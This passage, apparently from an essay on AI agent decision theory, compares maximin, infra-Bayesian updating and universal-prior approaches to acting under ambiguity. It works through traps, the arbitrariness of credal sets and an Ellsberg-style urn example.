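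Appel and Kosoy have a more general reply. An agent with low regret for every model in its class must do about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. If the world is favourable and a model in the class captures some of what makes it so, the agent will learn to exploit that. This is convincing when experiments risk little, as in Appel and Kosoy's setting, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no single step can lose much. But in the trap experiment, the agent could only find out that the better arm was safe by pulling it, at the risk of losing 1,000.

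Another objection is that maximin replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary set. If the lower limit for arm 2 were 0.29 instead of 0.4, arm 1 would have the better worst case and the agent would always choose it. Designers may find a range easier to defend than an exact probability, but the agent's choice can depend just as much on where the range ends.

It is also unclear why ignorance should lead to pessimism. Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. Aryal and colleagues offer a practical reason for pessimism, which is that the worst case gives a lower bound on what the agent will achieve. This bound matters most when some losses are permanent, but it holds only if the possibilities the agent considers include what actually happens.

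Maximin agents can also abandon their plans for no good reason. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Bet A pays 1 if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, and bet B pays 1 if it is black or yellow. A guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and B guarantees 2/3, so the agent plans to take B. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each distribution in the ordinary way, B's guaranteed chance of winning falls to 0, because there may be no black balls, while A's is still 1/3. The agent switches to A, although its original plan already took this possibility into account.

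The infra-Bayesian update avoids the switch by still counting what each bet would have earned in the cases the evidence has ruled out. Both bets would have paid on yellow, so each distribution keeps a bonus equal to the probability it gave to yellow. A is then worth 1/3 plus that probability, so its worst-case value is 1/3. B is worth the probability of black plus the probability of yellow, which is always 2/3, so the agent stays with B.

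Ebtekar and Cohen avoid maximin. They argue that a universal prior lets an agent act sensibly under this kind of ignorance while remaining fully Bayesian, because the prior assigns enough probability to ruin in novel situations. The agent's designers don't need to decide what belongs in a set, but they must choose L, and too large an L makes the agent as timid as too wide a set would.
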